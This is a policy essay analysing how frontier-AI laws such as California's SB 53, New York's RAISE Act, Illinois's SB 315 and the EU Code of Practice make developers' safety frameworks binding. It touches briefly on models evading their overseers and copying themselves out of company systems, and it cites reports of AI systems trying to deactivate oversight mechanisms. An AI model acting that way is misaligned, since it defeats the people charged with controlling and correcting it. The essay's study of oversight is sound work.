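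A regulator that cannot measure danger directly may base a rule on something it can measure, such as the size of a model. If size is a poor guide to danger, the rule will burden harmless models and miss harmful ones. California's governor made this objection, among others, when he vetoed SB 1047.

### The veto of SB 1047

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols before training and to be able to shut the models down. Before release, they would have had to assess risks and put reasonable safeguards in place. Outside auditors would have checked their work. The bill would have prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and it would have set up a state Board of Frontier Models.

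In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered models based on the cost and computing that went into them. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill's rules did not depend on where a system was used, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one. He said the bill was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis", by which he seems to have meant a study of how AI's abilities were developing.

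In a statement on the California State Senate website, the bill's author, Scott Wiener, replied that Newsom was criticising the bill for going both too far and not far enough, and rejected the suggestion that it had no empirical basis. Newsom's first two complaints are compatible, because a badly aimed rule can cover too much and too little at once. But the danger from small models is a reason to regulate them too, not to exempt large ones. Newsom's complaint about where systems are used also does not account for some of the risks the bill addressed, such as stolen weights, which are dangerous even if the developer's customers only used the model to summarise emails.

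The demand for evidence is more persuasive against the bill's ban on unreasonable risk than against its duty to write a safety protocol. To enforce the ban, officials and courts would have had to decide how much risk was unreasonable, with very little science to go on. The duty to write a protocol required much less of them. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the bill would mainly have required anyone who spent $100 million on a model to publish and follow safety protocols of their own choosing. He found this hard to reconcile with the veto message, in which Newsom wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted".

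CalChamber (2024), the state's main business lobby, welcomed the veto and said that work on regulating AI was "in its infancy". Newsom did not propose to wait indefinitely, and he convened a working group of academics. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) published the group's conclusions in June 2025 in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year to the day after the veto. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the provisions dropped from the vetoed bill, including the shutdown requirement, the duties before training and the annual outside audits.

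SB 53 still selects models by the amount of computing used to train them, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Newsom thus accepted the kind of test he had criticised, but in a law that mostly requires companies to publish and report information. If the test covers a company it shouldn't, the mistake burdens that company much less than it would have under SB 1047. The test still excludes the small, specialised models that worried him.

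### Computing as a stand-in for danger

Computing power is easy to measure, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) explains that it also appeals to regulators because only a few companies make the chips. A developer can also work out before training whether a model will exceed the limit. That matters for a rule about protecting weights from theft, because the rule has to apply as soon as the weights exist.

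Coglianese and Lazer describe a case where this sort of measurement works very well. A regulator can calculate a power station's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns, without a detector in the chimney, because chemistry fixes the relation between the two. No such fixed relation connects computing to danger. Schuett and colleagues call computing a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are themselves only a proxy for risk. They say regulators should use computing only as a first filter, to decide which developers must do a thorough risk assessment.

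The relation also changes over time. Suppose better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of ability each year. In three years, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵, so a new company could do it without coming near California's threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

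Developers can also reach frontier abilities without a huge training run. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways that Pistillo and Villalobos identified. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model (train it further on selected material), reuse parts of existing models, expand a model, or have it do much more computing each time it answers a question. SB 53 counts fine-tuning towards the total, but this makes little difference if the original model was small, since fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the computing used in initial training. *Beyond Training* found in September 2026 that no existing threshold regime attached any obligation to the computing that models do when answering.

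In January 2025, President Trump revoked the federal order that used a 10²⁶ threshold, but California and the EU continue to use this kind of threshold. *Beyond Training* still recommends thresholds for picking out models that need a closer look, but says they are not enough by themselves. That seems right, because a crude test is tolerable for deciding who must file a report but much less so for deciding who may release a model.

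*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) instead defines frontier AI by performance, as systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad range of tests. This definition is closer to what people worry about, but a company could not be sure the law covered a model until it had trained and tested it. According to Mondaq's *California Releases Comprehensive Report for AI Governance*, California's working group considered thresholds based on the developer's size and on the model's cost, properties and impact. SB 53 combines two of these by reserving some duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

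Someone then has to keep the thresholds up to date. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a comment by a legal research institute, warned that numerical thresholds were especially likely to become obsolete. The July draft of SB 53 let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation. Under the final law, the state's Department of Technology can only recommend changes, which take effect only if the legislature passes them. This leaves the decision to elected legislators, but they will probably take longer to correct a bad threshold than the attorney general would have.

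### Waiting is also a decision

A government that delays a rule until it knows more is choosing to let developers carry on as they are in the meantime. The other half of Bengio and colleagues' "evidence dilemma" is that if AI abilities jump suddenly, a government that waited for proof may have no time left to respond. California's working group also acknowledged this problem, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*.

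Whether to regulate now or wait for more research depends partly on how soon legislators would replace a crude rule. In an invented example, a crude security rule costs developers $300 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a theft that would do $50 billion of harm from 2% to 1%. It prevents $500 million of expected harm a year, for a net gain of $200 million. Another year of research would show how to get the same protection for $100 million a year. If legislators replace the crude rule as soon as that research is done, acting early gains $200 million. But if the crude rule stays in force for ten more years, it wastes $2 billion, and they should have waited.

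So the sceptics' argument about locking in mistakes depends on how hard it is to change a law, and a legislature can make that easier, for instance by giving the rule an expiry date. The size of the danger also matters. If the crude rule cut the chance of theft from 10% to 5%, it would be worth $2.2 billion in the first year alone, and acting early would be right even with the ten-year delay.

Waiting also helps only if evidence arrives in the meantime. Much of the relevant evidence is inside the companies, and a government that imposes no duties may know no more a year later. A duty to report thefts and test results requires little knowledge to write and produces some of the knowledge needed for better rules. A bad law is also easier to undo than the theft of a model, because a legislature can repeal the law, however slowly, but nobody can recall the model once copies have spread.

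### From principles to rules

To address this problem, Schuett and colleagues proposed that governments begin with broad principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level, and replace them with specific rules as good practice became clearer. They published the proposal in July 2024, shortly after the EU had passed its AI Act and before the SB 1047 veto. Meanwhile, regulators and independent third parties would supervise developers closely, perhaps with officials permanently based in the companies' offices. Governments would also urgently hire people who could judge what they saw.

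After reviewing nine safety practices, they concluded that governments could already be quite specific about what information developers must report. But they wanted to keep requirements for dangerous-capability tests general, because there were no established best practices and a detailed protocol might soon be out of date.

The proposal rests on seven stated assumptions, including that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that developers are best placed to invent new safeguards but have incentives that differ from the public's, and that regulators can judge those safeguards better than they can design them. Schuett and colleagues also assumed that developers could cope with legal uncertainty, since only a few very rich companies were building frontier systems at the time. They accepted that more detailed rules might be better from the start if some of these assumptions were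 wrong.

Regulators applying principles must use the most judgment in the early years, when they have the least expertise. Enforcing a speed limit takes only a working camera, but an official enforcing "acceptable risk" has to decide what that means for each model. The sceptics' worry about arbitrary decisions therefore applies most strongly at the beginning of the plan. Schuett and colleagues' answer is close supervision and urgent hiring, without which developers would largely decide for themselves what the principles required. They note that American nuclear regulation developed in the opposite direction, from concrete rules towards broader principles. But its regulators had their own experts to write those first rules.

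## How do existing laws make a developer's own framework binding?

American states had no comparable experts when they passed their first laws on frontier AI. Those laws left most of the technical content to developers, and states can penalise a developer for breaking its own rules. The EU imposes general duties and offers companies a shared code as one way to meet them. A legislature can also write developers' existing practices into a statute that binds them all. Under consumer-protection law, officials can act against a company that misleads people about its safety practices.

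To compare these routes, suppose a developer makes this promise in its framework: "Before we release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, an outside team will spend at least thirty days trying to defeat its safeguards." It then releases such a model after ten days of outside testing, and nobody is harmed.

### The state laws

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires a framework only from companies that exceed its computing threshold and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" one, according to the enacted text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in AGORA's online archive of AI laws.

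The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten topics. It must explain how the company sets capability thresholds and tests for them, which safeguards it applies, how it reviews those safeguards before a release or extensive internal use, and how it uses outside assessors. It must also cover how the company secures unreleased weights, responds to serious incidents, and handles the dangers of using models internally, including that a model might evade the people overseeing it. Finally, it must explain how the company takes account of standards and industry best practice, updates the framework, and makes sure its staff follow it.

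The law requires a framework to cover certain topics but leaves nearly all the details to the company. It doesn't require thirty days of outside testing, for example, and a company could probably comply by writing that it brings in outside assessors when it sees fit. But once the company in the example has written "thirty days" into its framework, it has to allow that much time.

A developer whose framework promises thirty days of testing breaks SB 53 if it stops at ten. The state's attorney general would need to prove only that the framework promised thirty days, not that the model was dangerous or that ten days was too short. This makes the law easy to enforce for officials who know little about biology. The law works much less well when the promise is vague, such as a promise of "appropriate" outside testing.

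The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Even for the smallest company required to have a framework, $1 million is less than a day's revenue. The statute has no rule for counting violations, so releasing a model after too little testing could count as one violation or, for example, as one for each version of the model.

When a large developer releases a new model, it has to publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. If the company falsely claimed in that summary that the outside team had spent thirty days, it would commit a separate violation, because SB 53 also prohibits false statements about a developer's compliance with its framework. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable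 at the time.

The company could instead have changed the promise. SB 53 requires it to review its framework at least once a year and lets it make changes at any time without anyone's permission. It has thirty days after making a material change to publish it. So the company might cut the testing period to ten days on a Monday, release the model the next day, and publish the change almost four weeks later. The attorney general could argue that the published version still bound the company when it released the model, but the wording of the statute does not settle the point.

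Some duties also apply to frontier developers with less revenue. They must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, and they may not mislead people about catastrophic risk. But the penalties apply only to large developers.

New York and Illinois have copied most of this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, according to the National Law Review. Both laws use California's definitions of a large frontier developer and of catastrophic risk, and its ten topics. The table compares SB 53 with the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

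| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| What the framework must describe | How the company "approaches" each topic | "In detail", how it "handles" each topic | How the company "approaches" each topic |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
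| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |

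If the company in the example released its model in December 2026, only California could penalise it under these laws. From 2027 New York could as well, and its law gives officials more powers. The new office can write regulations to implement the act, and can consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks or publish more information. It could perhaps also use regulations to explain what "in detail" means, which would make it harder for a company to comply by promising only "appropriate" testing. But the act does not clearly let the office tell a developer how long to test.

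Illinois's main addition is an annual independent audit of whether a developer has followed the law and its own framework. Illinois and New York also forbid large developers to operate a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a statement identifying the company and its main owners. This is a registration requirement, and developers don't need the state to approve their frameworks first.

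### The European Code

In the EU, the binding duties come from the AI Act. Article 55 doesn't mention safety frameworks, but it requires the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its equipment from attack.

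Developers' frameworks become relevant to the EU AI Act through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they are meeting their duties under the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the chapter on safety and security. Meta has not, so it must satisfy the Commission another way. Signing is optional, but the duties in Article 55 apply to every company whose model the Act covers.

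A signatory agrees to write a framework, send it to the Commission's AI Office, follow it and keep it up to date. The framework must explain how the company will assess and reduce systemic risks, how it will decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and who in the company is responsible for this work. Before putting a model on the EU market, the company must also send the AI Office a report justifying its conclusion that the risks are acceptable. It agrees not to put the model on the market unless it has reached that conclusion.

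The company still chooses most of its methods, but the Code limits the choice more than the American laws do. For example, SB 53 lets a developer decide which thieves its security should be able to stop, while the Code sets a minimum that includes employees, outside attackers who don't work for a state, and a model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems. The Code also requires signatories to cover harmful manipulation as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

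Suppose the company in the example has signed the Code, which requires it to follow its framework. Testing for ten days instead of thirty breaks that commitment, which is evidence that the company may have breached the AI Act. But the Code is only one way of complying with the Act, so the company might still show that ten days was enough, perhaps because the model was very similar to an older one that outsiders had already tested thoroughly. In California, failing to follow the framework would itself break the law.

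The company would also find it harder to escape its promise by rewriting it. If a new framework gave evaluators only ten days with a model before release, it would still have to meet the Code, which recommends at least twenty business days. The AI Office could therefore ask why ten days was enough and reject the answer. It would need expert staff to judge the answer well, while California's attorney general may not need such staff.

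The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account what the company promised under the Code. It can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, which none of the three state laws allows.

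### Turning common practice into a statute

SB 53 partly turned existing industry practice into law. In the statute's findings, the legislature noted that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice. This may be one reason the bill passed. CSIS found that the state bills most favourable to regulation had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored what the industry was doing had become law.

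California wrote the practice of having a framework into law but let each company decide what to promise. A legislature could also write a particular promise into law. If Congress copied the thirty-day sentence into a statute, the company in the example would be breaking federal law, whatever its framework said, and so would a rival that had never promised any outside testing. Neither company could change the number without persuading Congress. But Congress would have to choose a good number, and change it when testers found a better method.

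The federal proposals of 2026 mostly follow the states and codify duties to plan and report. On June 2, OpenAI published a proposal to write recent and pending state laws into federal law, an approach it called "reverse federalism" (Khan, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). That week, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required large developers to write and carry out plans for dealing with risks before they released new models (Axios, *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI*, 2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that these provisions closely tracked the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

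The House draft would also have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Overriding state law this way, called preemption, is the most contested part of every federal proposal. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed but thought its sweeping preemption made it harmful overall. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act.

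### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* describes duties much like those in SB 53. Developers would have to set up safety frameworks, publish reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the US Commerce Department. Evaluators registered with the department would also periodically examine each company and its models. Anthropic based the draft on a framework from June, which covered only companies that developed very large models and either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

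Anthropic's draft bill borrows some numbers from the state laws but uses them differently. SB 53 requires companies to plan for catastrophic risks, which it defines as a "foreseeable and material" risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if the danger met the same thresholds and was imminent. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

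Even then the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other federal agency could suspend one. The government had more freedom in June, when it made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks (The Straits Times, *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft might make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft would give the government the "ability to block or deter dangerous deployments". Both could be right, since the draft would create one clear power and rule out others that are less certain.

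Under this draft, a judge could not suspend the model in the example just because the company left out twenty days of testing. The Commerce Department would need to show an imminent danger, and the company skipped the testing that might have revealed one. The registered evaluators might notice the gap, but they would have to alert the department within 72 hours only if they found such a danger themselves.

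CNA reported that Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the draft after safety advocates complained.

### What Congress has done so far

Congress had not passed any comprehensive AI law by early December 2026 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*), so the state laws stand. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19, Trahan published an outline that would instead let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).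 She may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

Trahan's party won both houses of Congress in November and takes control in January, so a floor is more likely than it was in the summer, though President Trump could veto it. His administration has tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress, through an executive order and a policy statement proposed by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that neither is a statute, and the privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to override state law.

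### False claims about safety

Consumer-protection law can give a framework legal effect even where no AI law applies. The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive business practices, and the states have similar laws. Since the 1990s, the FTC has used the Act against companies that broke their own privacy policies. No general federal law required most websites to publish one, but a company that published a policy and didn't follow it could be deceiving its customers. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC accused it of violating an earlier order about misleading privacy promises.

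The FTC could treat the thirty-day promise in the same way. It would have to show that the promise was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their decisions, which might be difficult. Someone who uses a chatbot to summarise emails may not care how long experts tested whether it would help with biological weapons, although a hospital or a government department might. The FTC would have a stronger case if the company never meant to test for thirty days, or kept advertising the promise after abandoning it, than if it made the promise sincerely and later ran out of time. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. Instead, it gets an order against the company and can seek penalties if the company breaks the order.

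SB 53 removes one of these difficulties, because its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk doesn't depend on what customers care about. But neither law stops a company from testing poorly if it is honest about doing so. If the company had never promised thirty days of testing and had openly announced that it tested for ten, nobody could accuse it of deception.

This also matters for promises that are not legally binding on their own. In September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that called for internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, as are the Dumfries House Principles of December 2026. A company would not break the law just by ignoring either document, but it might if it also told customers that it was complying.

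### Have legislatures given their power away?

A law that orders a company to obey its own framework gives legal force to sentences that no legislator has read. American courts have sometimes struck down laws that let private parties make rules. The best-known case, *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), concerned a federal law for the coal industry. If the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal agreed on maximum working hours with representatives of more than half the miners, the rest of the industry had to accept those limits. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because it gave some companies power over competitors whose interests might conflict with their own.

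Congress then passed a new coal law that let boards of producers propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), the Court upheld this arrangement because the commission set the prices and the producers only helped.

The Court used similar reasoning in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telecoms companies pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet services, and a private company estimates how much the fund will need. A lower court had doubted that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) really checked the estimates. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the arrangement was lawful because the FCC kept the final decision.

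SB 53 doesn't have this safeguard, because no California official approves a framework or can change one. Its defenders would have to argue instead that a developer writing its own framework isn't making law for anyone else. The coal producers set hours for their competitors, but OpenAI's framework doesn't require Anthropic to do anything. The legislature decided which companies need a framework, what topics it must cover and what happens if a company breaks it. The company fills in the rest, much as it would in a contract.

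These cases were about acts of Congress, but states face limits too. In *Washington ex rel. Seattle Title Trust v. Roberge* (1928), the Supreme Court struck down a Seattle ordinance that let neighbours veto a home for elderly people. California's constitution also restricts delegation, but in *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), the state's supreme court allowed the city of Alhambra to tie its firefighters' pay to what Los Angeles paid its own. The court thought Los Angeles was unlikely to set the figure too high, because it would have to pay its own firefighters that much.

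That reasoning is less reassuring for AI, because a developer has an interest in a weaker rule when other people bear much of the risk. This may not make SB 53 unconstitutional, since the state could have chosen to have no rule. But the developer's interests cannot replace an official who checks the rule's content.

### Private rules in EU law

The argument that a company binds only itself fits the EU's Code less well, because all the signatories accept the same commitments. EU law relies more on official control. In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), a builder blamed cracks in a Dublin youth centre on the stone underneath. CEN, a private standards body, had written the European standard for such stone, but the EU's Court of Justice held that the standard was part of EU law and that the Court could interpret it. The Commission had requested the standard, supervised the work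 and published a reference to it, and products that met the standard were presumed to comply with EU law.

If private standards are part of the law, people should be able to read them. In *Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (2024), two non-profit groups asked the Commission for copies of toy-safety standards, which standards bodies normally sold. The Court held that the Commission had to provide them because of the public interest in knowing the law and checking whether others were obeying it.

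Anyone can read the Code of Practice for free, and the Commission assessed it before accepting it as a way to show compliance. But the Code doesn't create a presumption of compliance, which the AI Act reserves for formal European standards, so the Court might not treat it as part of EU law. Individual frameworks present a harder problem because a signatory sends its full framework to the AI Office but has to publish only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. If the AI Office judged the company in the example mainly by its thirty-day promise, the public might not be able to find out about the promise.

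### Does a company bind only itself?

The argument that a company makes rules only for itself is mostly right for SB 53, because the law doesn't change anyone else's legal rights. Its duties add to those under other laws. If someone used the model in the example to hurt people, the victims could still sue the company under ordinary liability law, and the company would not automatically win by proving it had followed its framework.

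But a legislature could easily change that by protecting companies from such lawsuits whenever they had followed their frameworks. Each company would then be writing limits on what its victims could claim. American railway fares once worked somewhat like this. Railways set their own fares, filed them with a federal commission, and then had to charge exactly those fares. In *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Maxwell* (1915), a ticket agent had quoted a passenger less than the filed fare. The Supreme Court held that the passenger had to pay the difference, because the law made the railway's filed fare binding on him too.

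Companies could also end up making rules for one another. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". For now, a developer seems free to depart from the consensus and explain why. If courts began to expect every framework to match the consensus, the largest developers could set the standard for smaller rivals by agreeing among themselves. The objection in *Carter Coal* would then apply much more directly.

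Preemption may be the most serious difficulty. Californians who think ten days of outside testing is too short can now ask their legislature to require thirty. Suppose Congress barred states from making such rules and left the length of testing to each developer's framework. The developer's choice would then be the only rule, and Californians could not change it by electing a different state legislature. The framework would still bind only the developer that wrote it, but Congress would have stopped states from giving their residents stricter protection.

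## What is the case for building binding rules on developers' frameworks?

Braithwaite (1982) made the case before frontier AI existed, arguing in *Enforced Self-Regulation* that governments should make companies write their own rules and then punish them for breaking them. Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, had noticed that companies sometimes inspected themselves more thoroughly than the state did. At one drug factory in Australia, the American parent company sent three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week each time. The health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew in advance.

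Under his plan, the government orders each company to write rules for its own circumstances. An agency takes public comments, then approves the rules or sends them back as too weak. It may not approve rules that fall below the legislature's minimum standards. A compliance group inside each company does most of the inspecting. If managers overrule the group, its director must tell the agency, and failing to do so is a crime.

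Braithwaite's main example was accounting. Many countries required "true and fair" accounts, a phrase so loose that a company in trouble could easily find an eminent accountant to defend what it had done. A single detailed code for all businesses would have been unworkable, because banks and small shops keep different books. If each company wrote its own detailed rules, prosecutors could hold it to them. A developer whose framework promises thirty days of outside testing could be held to that promise in the same way.

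He also thought such rules would change faster. When researchers discover a new industrial carcinogen, a general rule may take years to draft. Under his plan, every company would have to write stricter rules immediately, and willing companies would be following their new rules while the agency argued with the rest. An agency regulating AI could likewise require developers to write stricter rules after someone found a new way to trick models into giving dangerous help.

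Finally, a company would find it harder to disown rules it had written. Braithwaite argued that it could no longer "rationalize illegality by reference to the law's being an ass". American mine-safety officials had let mines replace a standard rule with an equally safe one of their own about 600 times since 1977. The officials told him they rarely had to cite a mine for breaking such a rule, and credited the companies' commitment to rules they had asked for. The rules may also have been easy to follow. Braithwaite conceded that companies would feel less committed when an agency had rejected their first draft, so rejecting drafts to protect the public also weakens this advantage.

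SB 53 adopts only part of the plan, leaving out the agency's approval and the minimum standards. It is closer to an American rule on oil spills that Braithwaite described. Companies that stored oil had to write a spill prevention plan and could be fined $5,000 a day for departing from it, but the Environmental Protection Agency reviewed the plan only after a spill. That rule still required an engineer to certify beforehand that the plan followed good practice, and SB 53 has no such requirement. The argument about speed is also weaker without an agency that can demand stricter rules, because a developer can loosen its framework as quickly as it can tighten it.

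### Prototypes for regulation

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written by Holden Karnofsky for the Carnegie Endowment, treats safety frameworks as prototypes for later laws. At the core of these frameworks are if-then commitments, which are pledges that tie safeguards to dangerous abilities. Karnofsky had worked with METR on the original idea for such frameworks.

His worked example concerns someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, but no deep expertise in weapons. If a model's advice would give this person a better than 10% chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon, the developer could release the model only in a way that reliably prevented users from getting such advice. The developer would also have to store the weights where terrorists were highly unlikely to reach them.

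Researchers can't directly test whether a model can help people make and release a biological weapon, because volunteers would have to do it. They could have the volunteers work with a harmless germ instead, which is slow and expensive, or they could quiz the model on biology. A model that fails an easy quiz probably can't help much with a weapon. Finding out which cheap tests are good enough takes trial and error, and Karnofsky wanted companies to start on that before legislators settled the details.

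He also thought people who disagreed about the danger could accept the same commitment. If testing costs $5 million a year and the safeguards cost $200 million, someone who thinks the dangerous ability is decades away expects to pay only for the tests, while someone who expects it next year gets a promise of safeguards.

Karnofsky expected voluntary commitments to come first, followed by industry standards and outside audits, and then by regulation based on what had worked. He guessed that regulation might be possible in about two years. California passed SB 53 after one year, and in June 2026 Anthropic (2026) still wrote that a mature system of independent evaluators did not exist. So legislators built on the voluntary commitments before anyone had tested them much. Karnofsky favoured encouraging companies to write their own commitments, but he thought it was probably too early to prescribe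 particular ones. He also wrote that "AI developers should be regulated more strictly than how they would regulate themselves".

### Stopping rivals from cutting back

When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, it warned that without the law developers could face "growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". In December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic added that companies could no longer quietly abandon these commitments.

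Under SB 53, developers can still openly abandon many of their safety commitments. Suppose one developer promises thirty days of outside testing and its rival promises five. SB 53 requires both to keep their promises, so the more careful company still releases each model twenty-five days later than it would with its rival's testing period. Its easiest way to catch up is to promise less. A law requiring at least twenty days of outside testing from every developer would cut the gap to ten. Competitive pressure is therefore an argument for a common minimum. It supports SB 53 mainly because, without the law, companies might stop publishing frameworks and test results altogether.

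Publication could put some pressure on the less careful company. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) argues that disclosure would help the public and policymakers tell responsible practices from irresponsible ones. That distinction might matter to a government department choosing a supplier, but probably less to someone who wants help with a spreadsheet.

Anthropic has an interest in this argument, since a law that requires what it already does burdens it little and may burden its competitors more. But its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published with its June 2026 framework, calls transparency alone "no longer sufficient" and proposes that governments be able to block or deter dangerous releases. The policy points to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious software flaws that year.

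### Trust but verify

California's working group called its approach "trust but verify". It wanted developers to publish their risks, safeguards, security practices and test results, and called for outside risk assessments, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025).

The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a guide to carrying out this approach, in November 2026. In it, Ziosi (2026) and twelve co-authors led by Scott Singer write that SB 53 trusts companies to design their own safety practices because they hold much of the relevant expertise. In return, the companies disclose the evidence behind those practices, and public bodies check their claims. One of the co-authors has since joined Anthropic, another now works for the California office that receives incident reports,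 and an adviser to the project has joined OpenAI.

Under SB 53, the state relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they say. The law requires no outside audits, and Ziosi and her co-authors themselves say that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. Even good auditors may struggle. The National Law Review points out that the working group's own report describes AI systems that tried to deactivate their oversight mechanisms, and asks whether outsiders can verify that such systems are under control.

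Supporters of these laws often fail to distinguish four claims: that developers know what works, that they cannot claim their own promises are impossible to keep, that lawmakers can learn from their frameworks, and that developers have already agreed to the rules. Even if all four are true, they justify different kinds of law.

### Do developers know what works?

Developers know their own models and staff better than anyone else, which is a good reason to let them write the first draft of the rules. An official who starts from scratch will probably leave out something that any engineer at the company would have mentioned.

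However, some of the knowledge in the frameworks came from outside the companies. Google DeepMind and Anthropic drew heavily on security guidelines from RAND, a research organisation, according to the Carnegie Endowment paper. Zhang and colleagues describe a full framework that the non-profit Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published in July 2025 for other developers to adopt. A legislature could start from one of these texts, or from the best parts of several companies' frameworks.

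The analogy with older industries also has limits. Mining companies had seen many roofs collapse before they wrote plans to prevent it. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that if-then commitments had "little mature science to draw on" and that many of the tests might look ill-conceived within a year or two. Developers may know very little about preventing a catastrophe, even if they know more than the government.

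A developer may choose not to write down what it knows. Braithwaite thought companies were often better able than governments to regulate companies' conduct, but not necessarily more willing, so he wanted an agency to approve their rules. Developers' knowledge is therefore a reason to use their frameworks as a first draft of the binding rules, which someone else then checks.

### Can a company call its own promise impossible?

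Companies often fight regulation by arguing that nobody could comply with it. A developer that has promised thirty days of outside testing would have trouble arguing this about a rule that requires the same. If several of its rivals have made the same promise, the rest of the industry will also find the argument harder to make.

A legislature could use this much as Braithwaite described for coal mining. US Steel had 3 injuries that made a miner miss work for every 200,000 hours worked in its underground mines, while Westmoreland Coal had 21. Five of the twenty largest producers had rates below 6. Braithwaite suggested that Congress could tell the agency to approve a company's rules only if the agency expected them to bring the company's rate below 6. In AI, eleven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared already include safeguards against the theft of model weights, so a legislature could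 require such safeguards from every large developer with little risk of demanding something they can't do.

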